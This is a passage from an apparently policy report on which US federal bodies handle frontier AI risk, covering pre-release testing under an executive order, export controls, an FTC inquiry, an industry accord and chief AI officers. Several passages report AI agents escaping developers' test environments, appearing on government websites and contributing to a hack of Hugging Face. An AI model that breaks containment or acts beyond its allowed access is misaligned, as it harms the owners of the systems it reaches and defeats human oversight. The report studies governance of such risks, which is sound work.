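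Information could still be valuable, especially if it concerns the underlying model. If an agency's question leads a developer to fix a dangerous flaw, the fix may protect every customer who uses the same model, whereas a contract term that keeps claimants' records out of training data protects only those claimants.

The government's influence over a developer can extend beyond its own contracts, because it can also restrict what its contractors use. Anthropic stood to lose business from both the Pentagon and the companies that work for it, but it still refused the term and went to court. Its decision shows that a developer may accept a heavy loss over a term it considers important, though others might not do the same.

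Agencies have even less leverage when they buy AI as part of a larger product, as many do, because the seller may not control the underlying model. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that such sellers can still be responsible for meeting GSA's requirements, although they may depend on the developer for information about changes and incidents. If an agency downloads a free model, it may have no seller to bargain with. OMB exempts models under free, open-source licences from the contract terms in M-26-04 and only tells agencies to examine the models before use.

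Under the appeals court's reading of FASCSA, an agency head might also exclude a developer that failed to control its agents, because the statute covers the risk that someone will introduce "unwanted functionality" and the court did not require a hostile motive. The possibility of exclusion would give developers a reason to take more care, but it would not have kept the agents away from the Education Department's website, which was open to anyone on the internet.

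## Which federal bodies deal with frontier AI risk

Chief AI officers had no role when OpenAI's agents appeared on government websites, but other federal bodies deal with frontier developers directly. Most can examine a model only if its developer agrees, and the few that can compel a developer to act were given that power for other purposes, such as controlling exports.

### CAISI and its testing agreements

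CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department, tests AI models by agreement with their developers. According to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test their models before release since 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Many other leading developers have since joined them.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025 and told it to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

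If CAISI's testers found that an unreleased model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus, they could tell the developer, suggest a fix and warn other officials, but the developer could still release the model. A developer that expected an embarrassing result could also decline the test.

The James Madison Institute thinks voluntary testing is enough. It argues that the administration "does not need coercive authority to accomplish its goals" and fears that officials with more power would hold up models to extract political concessions.

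### The June 2026 order on pre-release access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a preview of its Mythos model, which found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company did not release the model to the public, and the White House began considering testing such models before release. An early, unsigned draft order would have made the tests mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

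A later draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model, while companies wanted 14. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) relays reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and by then an influential outside voice on AI, called the president to warn that the measure would help China. Trump pulled back in May. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which set a 30-day window and made participation voluntary.

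Section 3 of the order, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), sets out the process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
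3. If the model does cross it, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, who may have the model for some time before the public does, though news reports often describe the period as coming before public release. Because the period is "up to" 30 days, a developer that gave the government three days would still be within the terms. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that Trump set no criteria for choosing the partners.

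Trump told the three agencies to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, but did not mention CAISI itself. CAISI's civilian testers therefore have at most an advisory role, and the NSA makes the decision. Because the tests cover only cyber capabilities, they don't address loss of control unless it involves hacking.

Trump cited his general powers as president and no particular statute, which limits what his officials can demand. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that he could not have required developers to get approval without a statute authorizing it, and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt. Biden could require developers to submit reports under Executive Order 14110 because he had invoked the Defense Production Act.

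Most of the order is about defence. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse, with volunteers from industry, to find software flaws and distribute fixes. CISA must help agencies, states and small operators such as rural hospitals get access to defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. In the blackout example, the electricity company might receive a fix for its control software before the criminals found the flaw. The fix would work even if the criminals used a model the NSA had never seen.

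### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August 2026, but the White House has kept it private. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft.

On 3 August an official confirmed to CBS News that the White House would discuss the framework with companies the next day, but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The document was still private in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and in mid-October. That month, in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments,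 some of which run their own tests.

People familiar with the matter told Politico that the government would vet only the top products of US developers and exempt cheaper AI, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. That would save effort, but criminals only need a model that can find a flaw in an electricity company's software, and a cheap or foreign model may be able to do that a year after the top models can.

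The timing of the tests leaves another gap. A company may run a model inside its own test network for weeks before the model is ready to share with any partner, and a pre-release review would come too late if the model escaped during that time.

### Where officials have used compulsion

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The department did not rely on Trump's order to do this. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it shut out everybody, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an essay by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. The Brennan Center (2026) identifies one of the models as Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5.

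The department used export-control law, which exists to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands. Rozenshtein complains that the government has enormous power to treat frontier AI as a national security asset but no coherent rules on when to use it.

Later in June, OpenAI appeared to be limiting its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of US companies at the government's request. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) also describes reports of this request and notes that the procedures and definitions for the voluntary reviews were still unpublished in July.

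The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the two episodes proved Trump had created a system of involuntary approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the August framework is voluntary in name only. But Trump's text states that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, and a request to OpenAI is not an order. Still, OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and would have had good reason to agree.

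The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, expects the administration to use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Axios' newsletter *AI+ Government* calls this way of governing, by intervening in particular companies without clear rules, a "shadow AI policy".

Export controls are also a crude way to reduce frontier risk. Officials can use them to cut off users, but the controls don't let testers inspect the model or help the developer identify what to repair. They also restrict access based on nationality, even though American criminals are as dangerous as foreign ones.

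The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and testimony from a company it suspects of unfair or deceptive practices, and can take the company to court. Cato reports that the FTC is investigating OpenAI over a loss-of-control incident that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. An FTC official told Reuters in September that the investigation also covers Anthropic and other labs. The FTC may therefore learn more about what went wrong than CAISI or the NSA could, but only after the incident and under a law written to protect consumers.

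Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents". This applies more easily to a criminal gang than to a developer whose agent went outside the limits of a test, because the main federal hacking law generally requires intent.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). They agreed to internal controls, external audits and regular discussions on safety standards, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

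An outside auditor could be valuable if it saw how a company contains its agents during training, a stage the June order barely covers. However, a company that dismissed its auditor would break its commitment but not the law. Cato complains that nobody knows which agency is responsible for judging whether companies keep such commitments, or what would count as breaking them.

### The Clayton task force

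Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, five days after the signing. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes a post in which he presented the force as following from the accord. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is director of national intelligence and therefore the president's main intelligence adviser. Clayton is a corporate lawyer by training and ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020.

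The three vice-chairs are Michael, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President JD Vance and Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. If the group's 120 days started with the announcement, its report is due on 1 February 2027.

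Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which relies on press accounts of the force's charter, lists risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services, water and biosecurity among the force's subjects. The force's report must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the force will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

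Under its reported charter, the force is to consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. In the summer, OpenAI could choose when to tell agencies that its agents had been on their websites. Under such a requirement, it could not have waited.

Other parts of the charter make a strong recommendation less likely. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, officials expect the force to rely mainly on industry to manage risk. The force will look for ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". A general duty to report incidents would probably need a new law, unless a president used the Defense Production Act as Biden did. After the 120 days, the White House could extend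 the force's work or hand it to an agency.

Clayton has answered calls for firmer rules by saying he expects "mechanisms developed in dialogue", as in other industries, and pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. The comparison is less reassuring than he may have intended, because both regulators can compel the firms they supervise, while his task force cannot bring enforcement actions. The SEC brought more than 2,300 while he ran it. He also argues that "the risk of not being first is high", because a country that falls behind its adversaries would find every other AI risk harder to handle.

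House Democrat Lori Trahan said the initiative lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and fellow Democrat Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it would produce real protections or only publicity.

### The FRONTIER Act and other proposals

Trahan seems to have worked on an alternative in Congress, the FRONTIER Act. Nextgov indexed *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) under her name and that of Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, which suggests that both are involved in the bill. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a House committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. After the Hugging Face incident, he also wanted to add language on *containment*, the measures that keep a model inside the environment its developer has set for it.

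A containment rule could, for instance, require a developer to disconnect its test machines from the internet or to report any agent that escaped. Either requirement would apply during training and testing, before the NSA's 30 days begin. The bill had evidently not become law by October, when Trahan was still asking for a strategy that Congress had authorised.

Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* describes two more bills. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems, along with more transparency. This would make audits like those promised in the accord mandatory. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident.

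In late October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, capabilities could improve faster than outside testers expect, and testing models only just before release would give the government little notice.

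### What role chief AI officers have

Trump gave chief AI officers no role in the June order, and press accounts of the other arrangements don't mention them. The list of task force members is incomplete, so a chief AI officer could be a member. The table shows what each body could do in autumn 2026.

| Body or arrangement | Legal basis | What it can see | What it can require of developers | Role of chief AI officers |
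|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Models that developers submit | Nothing | No formal role in its tests |
| NSA, Treasury and CISA | Executive Order 14409 | Covered models, for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Nothing | Not named in the order |
| Commerce Department export controls | Export-control law | No right to test models | Cutting off foreign users | None |
| FTC | Federal Trade Commission Act | Company records and testimony | Answers to its investigators; it can also sue | None |
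| White House accord | A promise by the companies | Whatever the companies and auditors share | Nothing | None reported |
| Clayton task force | White House charter | What agencies and outsiders tell it | Nothing; it can recommend | None among the reported members |

The officers' council has no known link to these bodies. OMB chairs the council, but the two jobs Trump gave OMB's director in the June order don't involve the council. The director is to advise CISA on cyber defence and look for grant money for AI that finds software flaws.

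Bill English, chief information officer and chief AI officer at the GSA's inspector general's office, discussed the order at a MeriTalk event in July. "We do have a mandate," he said, referring to strengthening agencies' cyber defences with AI. Strictly speaking, Trump gave that task to Homeland Security, which acts through CISA and can issue binding directives to civilian agencies. English wanted agencies to assess their AI continuously, because a system can change within weeks of its annual review.

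He also called AI agents overhyped, saying they could not yet make complex decisions without human judgment. That is sensible advice for an agency choosing software, but an agent too unreliable to process a benefits claim can still do damage on someone else's website.

Chief AI officers may not be told what the testers find. Trump told the testing agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but did not mention the agencies that buy the models. If the NSA found that the model summarising claimants' medical records was unusually good at breaking into computers, the benefits agency would want to know before it let the model open files by itself, but no one would have a duty to tell its CAIO. Giving agencies a secure summary of the findings on the models they use would be a small change.

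### Why specialists do the testing

The NSA and CAISI are clearly better placed than dozens of separate agencies to test the cyber capabilities of frontier AI models. A serious test may use unpatched software flaws, so the test itself could guide attackers. The people who run it need security clearances and hacking expertise, which a chief data officer who is also the chief AI officer is unlikely to have.

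Developers would also hesitate to give an unreleased model to two dozen departments, any of which could leak it. Under the June order, developers deal with a few bodies, and the government must protect the developers' secrets and guard against insider threats. According to Outlook India, the Washington Post reported that intelligence agencies have sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models. Clayton's appointment gives them a prominent role.

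Classified tests don't require secret rules. Reed, a Semafor columnist, defends the secrecy, though he notes that critics compare the framework with drug approval and car safety, where nobody would accept secret tests. He thinks no one can certify a model as safe yet, and that the useful part of the testing is a head start on offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which any government would keep private.

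Reed's defence works for the tests, but developers need to know whether the rules apply to their models. Tech Policy Press proposes a compromise in which officials keep the benchmarks classified but publish a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers know which models to expect a review for. The White House could do this without giving attackers anything useful. If Reed is right about the purpose, agencies should also avoid treating a model as safe just because the government has reviewed it.

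In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy while technology companies offered ideas to keep federal contracts flowing. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, welcomed the June order but wants the government to be able to block a dangerous release. Cato, by contrast, worries that a president could already pull a model on a whim, perhaps to punish a company whose product seems too "woke". A statute could address both concerns by letting officials stop a release on stated grounds and letting the company challenge them in court.

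### Staff for frontier testing

A law would still need people to carry it out, and the government lost many of its newest AI specialists in the mass cuts of 2025. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a late October commentary, calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise at once. Rajeev Gupta, a co-founder of the insurance company Cowbell, doubts that the government can oversee frontier models by itself. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*, he suggested a public-private body with regulatory authority, funded by the laboratories.

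Suppose five developers each finish six models a year that cross the threshold, and the government gets the full 30 days to test each one. The testers would have 30 reviews a year, totaling 900 days, so they would usually be working on two or three models at once. With the 90 days in the earlier draft, they would be working on about seven at once. They would also have to update the tests as models improved.

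Trump responded in June by telling the Office of Personnel Management to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists within 60 days through the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme. Some of them could test models, but the order does not reserve any for that work or provide new money for it. CAISI and the NSA would have to compete for these specialists with the companies whose models they test.

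## How AI use and AI risk come to be confused

Frontier model testers and the chief AI officers (CAIOs) who review their own agencies' software do different jobs, but both say they manage AI risk. People could use the term for both kinds of risk without noticing the difference. They could take the existence of CAIOs as proof that the government has AI risk under control. They could also let fears about frontier models shape how they judge ordinary agency tools, and judge frontier models by standards meant for those tools.

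Shared words are easy to document, but there are few clear examples of the other mistakes, and some cases that look like confusion turn out not to be.

### The same words for both risks

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced its accord with technology companies and Trump's order on terminology, which Robles (2026) covered together in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The accord uses "super intelligence" for the advanced systems that the companies build, while the order uses it for AI of every kind. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the White House also used the phrase for America.gov, a portal Trump launched the same day where people can ask about government services in plain language.

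In the text printed by Hindustan Times, Trump justified the name "Super Intelligence" by citing the capabilities of "today's frontier systems", which ordinary agency software does not have. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports that the Marine Corps had to explain to its personnel in October that the rules on security, privacy and responsible use still apply under the new name. It also reports that the Navy has asked for "Super Intelligence" concepts for laying out the systems inside a new attack submarine, which is a design task.

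Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* gives the example of a government report on the risks of "super intelligence", which could be about today's chatbots, agents that act on a person's behalf, or a hypothetical machine smarter than any human. The executive branch may soon publish such a report, since Trump's order applies to its reports and Clayton's task force is due to finish in February 2027. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* expects the term to spread to solicitations and guidance, and warns that federal wording could diverge from state laws and international standards. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* says the order creates a "terminology challenge" for organisations that run AI governance programmes.

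An inflated name could also affect agency staff. Simon Coghlan, a digital ethics lecturer at the University of Melbourne, thinks the term "exaggerates the current capacities of AI", according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*. A claims examiner told that a super intelligence recommended denying a claim may be slower to check the dates in the medical file.

Claimants have more to fear from the legal definition that Trump's science adviser must propose in late November. It must reflect the abilities Trump described, which are those of frontier systems, and the adviser must say whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. If Congress adopted a definition that covered only very capable systems and applied it to the laws behind OMB's memoranda, a small model that scores benefit applications might no longer count as AI, and the agency could use it without an impact assessment.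 But the adviser could just as well recommend a broader definition.

The word "safety" caused confusion before the renaming. The General Services Administration has an "AI Safety team" that reviews potentially high-impact uses, as Langevin notes. The Federation of American Scientists, which published her article, also has AI Safety fellows, and one of their projects concerns independent assessment of frontier models under the June 2026 order (*From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*). "Safety" can therefore refer either to whether a fraud screen wrongly flags honest people or to who tests a frontier model before its release.

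The Biden administration's web page *Government Use of AI* described OMB's guidance to agencies beside a photograph of Biden signing an order on "AI safety and security". The photograph was appropriate because that order also created the CAIO requirement, but the caption fits the order's provisions on developers better than those on agencies.

Journalists have kept using "safety" for the Commerce Department's testing centre, although Lutnick removed the word from its name in 2025. The headline of PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls it the "U.S. center for AI safety". By November the centre had changed its name again, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order's definition of super intelligence is broad enough to include spam filters.

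Researchers have not settled the vocabulary either. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, which would include the wrongly denied benefits claim. It also notes that influential international reports use "safety" for the full range of risks from advanced AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a narrower usage, the "Catastrophic Conception", in which the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. It gives Wikipedia's article on AI safety as an example of shifting from a broad usage to the narrower one, since the article begins with accidents and misuse in general, then says the field is particularly concerned with existential risk.

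*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the same loose use of terms among people who disagree about the danger. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns of catastrophe, seems to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Aidan Gomez, who criticised the focus on existential risk at an international AI summit, used "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. Officials who borrow these terms also blur the differences between them.

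### A list of top AI officers

Ahead of a conference in March 2026, ExecutiveGov, a trade site for government contractors, published a guide to the "top AI officers in government". It says federal chief AI officers are becoming some of the most influential decision-makers in government, but it identifies only four of the ten people it profiles as chief AI officers. They work at the Food and Drug Administration, the Treasury, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

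The guide puts national AI policy, the testing of frontier AI and office software under one heading. Its first profile is of David Sacks, then the White House AI and crypto czar, who, according to the guide, wrote most of a presidential order to limit state regulation of AI. Another is of Helena Fu, an Energy Department official, who said her department had run exercises on how AI could be misused for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The Treasury's Paras Malik appears on the same page for an AI strategy and a small pilot of a chat service for staff.

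The heading is a loose label, not a claim about who controls which risk. The guide's readers want to sell to the government, so they have good reason to follow all ten people. A congressional aide could work out who deals with frontier risk from the profiles, but not from the heading. The same guide today would presumably start with Clayton, the intelligence chief.

An older list, GovCIO Media's *The CAIOs Leading Responsible AI Development Across Government*, has the opposite fault. The people in it are CAIOs, but the title describes them as leading AI "development". According to the entry on Homeland Security's officer at the time, he oversaw the department's acquisition and use of AI.

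### Chief AI officers as reassurance

No official seems to have claimed outright that CAIOs protect the public from frontier models. The closest is a 2024 TechRadar headline, *White House demands all government agencies must appoint an AI officer*, which goes on to say that the officers would "help mitigate risks". According to the article, they would assess AI's impact on safety, security, civil rights and market competition. A reader could easily take this to mean that every department would have a general AI watchdog.

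The official statement was more careful. According to BTW Media, Vice President Kamala Harris said the government needed senior leaders responsible for "overseeing the adoption and use of AI" and described the appointments as "internal oversight".

A job title can mislead on its own. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, has begun to call himself the federal chief AI officer as well (FedScoop's *The US government has its first federal chief AI officer*). The new title sounds like responsibility for AI throughout the country, but it came amid the administration's push to get agencies to use more AI.

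Seeing agencies use AI well might also give the public unwarranted confidence in the government's ability to regulate it. Langevin cites a Pew survey in which 44% of Americans trusted the government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. She argues that agencies could earn trust by using AI well, because the government is a model user of AI as well as a regulator. She distinguishes the two roles, and she may be right about trust. But a well-run benefits system is little evidence that the government can control frontier models.

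In autumn 2026, people who discussed the government's record on frontier risk pointed to things other than Chief AI Officers. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* said that Washington was "not starting from scratch", citing the voluntary pre-release review. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, wanted a classified briefing on frontier testing. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, a vice-chair of Clayton's task force, talked about testing by developers, independent audits and existing liability law. He added that officials would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves.

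If legislators believed that CAIOs were handling frontier risk, they could leave no one responsible for it. There is little sign that this has happened. Sanger and Volz described "government paralysis" in September in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, but they attributed it to disagreement about whether there was any danger and to Trump's fear of losing to China. House speaker Mike Johnson also warned that emergency legislation would lose the race with China, and both parties were internally divided. These reasons are enough to explain the inaction without any misunderstanding about CAIOs.

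### Judging one risk by the standards of the other

A July 2026 talk by Bill English, chief AI officer of the GSA inspector general's office, seems at first to confuse AI use with AI risk, because he cited the June order on advanced models but gave advice mostly about agencies' own tools. According to MeriTalk, he wanted agencies to move quickly where the risk is low and cautiously with "things that impact citizens", and he expected the biggest early gains from back-office work such as summarising case files.

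But English is also his office's chief information officer, and he had good reason to bring up the order. A model that finds software flaws makes his office harder to defend even if the office never uses it. A listener might have thought that the order requires agencies to assess their AI tools continuously, but that was English's own recommendation. The misunderstanding would be small, and an agency that acted on it would probably be better run.

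His remark that AI agents are overhyped would be a better example if anyone took it as a judgment about frontier risk. Kratsios came closer to confusing AI use with AI risk when he proposed regulation by use case and sector as a principle for all AI.

Some critics worry about the reverse, that fear of frontier models crowds out attention to ordinary ones. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that talk of autonomous machines escaping human control misdirects public concern and derails policy. By Sinha's count, safety fears have taken over the debate about AI at least once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause in large experiments. In 2026, Congress was debating rogue agents while some agencies still had not accounted for safeguards due in April. That timing fits Sinha's complaint, but the autumn alarm can't have caused the delay, because the agencies were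 already late when it began.

Misdirected oversight would still delay useful reviews. Suppose a committee, alarmed by rogue agents, told the benefits agency's CAIO to check every high-impact use for dangerous capabilities. The CAIO has two reviewers, who each work 220 days a year, and an ordinary review takes 20 days, so they can complete 22 reviews a year. If the extra check adds five days to each review, they can complete only 17, and the people whose claims depend on the other five systems wait longer for protection. The reviewers would probably learn nothing that the NSA's testers didn't already know.

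### Whether the two risks can be separated

Some people would say that mixing AI use and AI risk is often not a mistake, because an agency that runs a capable AI agent on an important system creates one way for frontier risk to turn into harm.

A model in a developer's test network has to get out before it can damage anyone else's systems, but a model that an agency has connected to its payment system already has the access it would need to do damage. America.gov runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and the administration expects the site to handle passport renewals and Medicare enrolment later this year. Developers with large security teams lost control of their agents in the summer, and an agency that has just lost much of its technical staff is unlikely to do better.

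Reviewing each agency's use separately could also hide a shared fault. Suppose twenty agencies rent the same model, and an update makes it slightly more likely to ignore its limits. Each agency's CAIO sees two odd events in a month and puts them down to bad luck. Someone who saw all forty would suspect the model. The frontier problem would first show up as small, separate problems with agency use.

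Several authors want to treat the risks together, for different reasons. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) objects that the recent narrowing of AI safety to existential risk has overshadowed decades of engineering work on reliable systems. It proposes basing the whole subject on that older work, so that work on immediate problems helps with longer-term ones. This suits the benefits agency, where monitoring, limited access and an off switch would help against both an ordinary error and an agent that misbehaved.

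Gary Barlet, of the cybersecurity company Illumio, complains that most discussion of AI governance is about the models. In MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, he says that agencies should also know where they use AI, what it can access, and "how to contain the impact of a failure or compromise". Bill Wright, of the data storage company Everpure, adds that an attacker who altered an AI system's logs could destroy the audit trail along with the system. Their companies sell products for these problems, so both men have an interest in the conclusion, but it is sensible.

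A US Senate subcommittee also considered the two together at a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September, when its members asked witnesses about both guardrails for AI and ways to harden government computer systems (LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). The pairing was reasonable because an agency's defences matter whether an AI agent belongs to the agency or to an outsider.

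The overlap between AI use and AI risk has limits. The incidents that alarmed legislators in 2026 began in developers' own training and tests. No agency had deployed the OpenAI agents that appeared on government websites, so better reviews of agency use would not have prevented this.

AI use and AI risk probably overlap most in the armed forces, where a capable agent could do the most damage. The Pentagon wants an "SI-First" military and plans to add more models to its generative AI platform, according to ExecutiveGov. But OMB's rules do not apply to National Security Systems, so even if agency use turned out to be a major route for frontier risk, the CAIO's ordinary review would miss much of it.

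*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* argues for keeping the categories separate because vague terms let people argue about different scenarios without noticing. It proposes using "existential risk" only for human extinction. Officials could be just as precise and still let the same staff work on both risks. An agency can have one team limit what its AI agents may access, as long as nobody reports that team's success as progress against dangerous models in general.

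The Treasury may already be close to having one office deal with both the department's own uses of AI and the dangers of the models behind them. It is helping to develop the classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* named the office under the Treasury's CAIO, Paras Malik, as a likely participant. But that office's formal remit is mostly internal, and the Treasury has published little about which of its staff will do the testing.

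## Ways to extend the officers' duties to frontier risk

Any role the Treasury's chief AI officer has in testing models' cyber capabilities would come from a presidential order, not from the OMB memorandum that defines the post. Other officers would need a similar assignment to work on frontier risk. OMB, the president and Congress could each give them one, within different limits.

### What controlling frontier risk requires

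Consider again the criminals who use a frontier model to cut off a region's electricity. A government that wanted to prevent the attack, or limit the damage, would need to do six things:

1. See the model before its release, because a developer may be unable to undo a release.
2. Get information from the developer, including what went wrong in training and testing.
3. Test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in a power company's control software.
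4. Order the developer to change or delay the model if the results are alarming.
5. Respond to incidents that affect several agencies at once.
6. Deal with other governments, since the developer, the attackers and the victims may be in different countries.

Federal testers still depend on developers' consent, and export controls are a crude way to force a change. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that export controls made two of America's most capable models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June. He wants a middle course. One possibility would be to let a developer keep selling a model with its hacking capabilities blocked while engineers fixed the problems that concerned the testers.

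Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that it is entirely possible the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies. If so, China has fuller access to frontier models than the US government gets from a 30-day review.

The table shows how well five ways of involving chief AI officers (CAIOs) would meet these needs. "By law" means Congress would first have to give someone the power.

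| Need | Frontier questions in OMB's rules | Reports of abnormal behaviour | Sector risk assessments | CAIO Council as coordinator | Lead body, with CAIOs as its arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See models before release | No | No | No | No | By law |
| Get information from developers | Some, from suppliers | By law | Little | Only what members pass on | By law |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | No, but agencies can ask for results | No | No | No | Yes, by its own testers |
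| Order a change or delay | No, but agencies can refuse to buy | No | Only where a regulator already has the power | No | By law |
| Respond across agencies | A little, by showing who uses which model | Yes, as early warning | Helps with planning | Partly | Yes |
| Deal with other governments | No | It could share reports | No | Little | Yes, if the president assigns it |

### Frontier questions in OMB's rules

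OMB could require agencies to ask four questions before they put a frontier model to a high-impact use:

- Which model, and which version, does the system run on?
- Who has tested it for dangerous capabilities, and what did they find?
- Has it acted outside its instructions, in tests or in use?
- Will the developer tell the agency when the model changes?

OMB could require chief AI officers to ask suppliers about frontier risk by revising M-25-21 and M-25-22, and GSA could add matching duties to its standard clause for suppliers. Neither step would need a new law. OMB came close to such a requirement in 2024, when it encouraged agencies to ask for red-teaming results on dual-use foundation models, but it dropped the advice a year later. No official or outside group appears to have proposed compulsory questions, so this option is the report's own.

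The current rules already provide some of what is needed. Agencies must reassess a high-impact system after a significant modification, which OMB defines as an update that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. If a developer's update let a summarising model open files and change records by itself, the benefits agency would have to reassess it. At present that reassessment would cover only the agency's own use, but OMB could add the question about behaviour outside instructions.

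OMB already makes agencies consider, as a frontier developer would, whether outsiders could do harm with a model they share. An agency must share the AI models built for it, including their weights, with the rest of the government, and publish AI code where practicable. It can withhold either if sharing would create an identifiable risk to national security or public safety. The CAIO must ensure that the agency handles this sharing properly. Few agencies build models capable enough to make the risk hard to judge.

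The extra questions would take time, but agencies could share the work. Suppose 100 high-impact uses run on ten frontier models, and a reviewer needs five days to get the answers for each use. That comes to 500 days, much of it spent asking the same developers the same things. If GSA instead spent 15 days preparing a file on each model, and agencies needed half a day to read the file for each use, the total would be 200 days. Reviewers could read published system cards without a security clearance, but they would need one to see the NSA's test results unless the NSA wrote an unclassified summary.

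An agency would learn only about models it was buying, and its only recourse would be to refuse to buy one, which most frontier developers could ignore without much loss. The questions are still worth asking because the answers would help agencies protect their own systems. The easiest improvement is to add the model's name and version to OMB's use case inventory, which currently has no fields for them.

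### Reports of abnormal model behaviour

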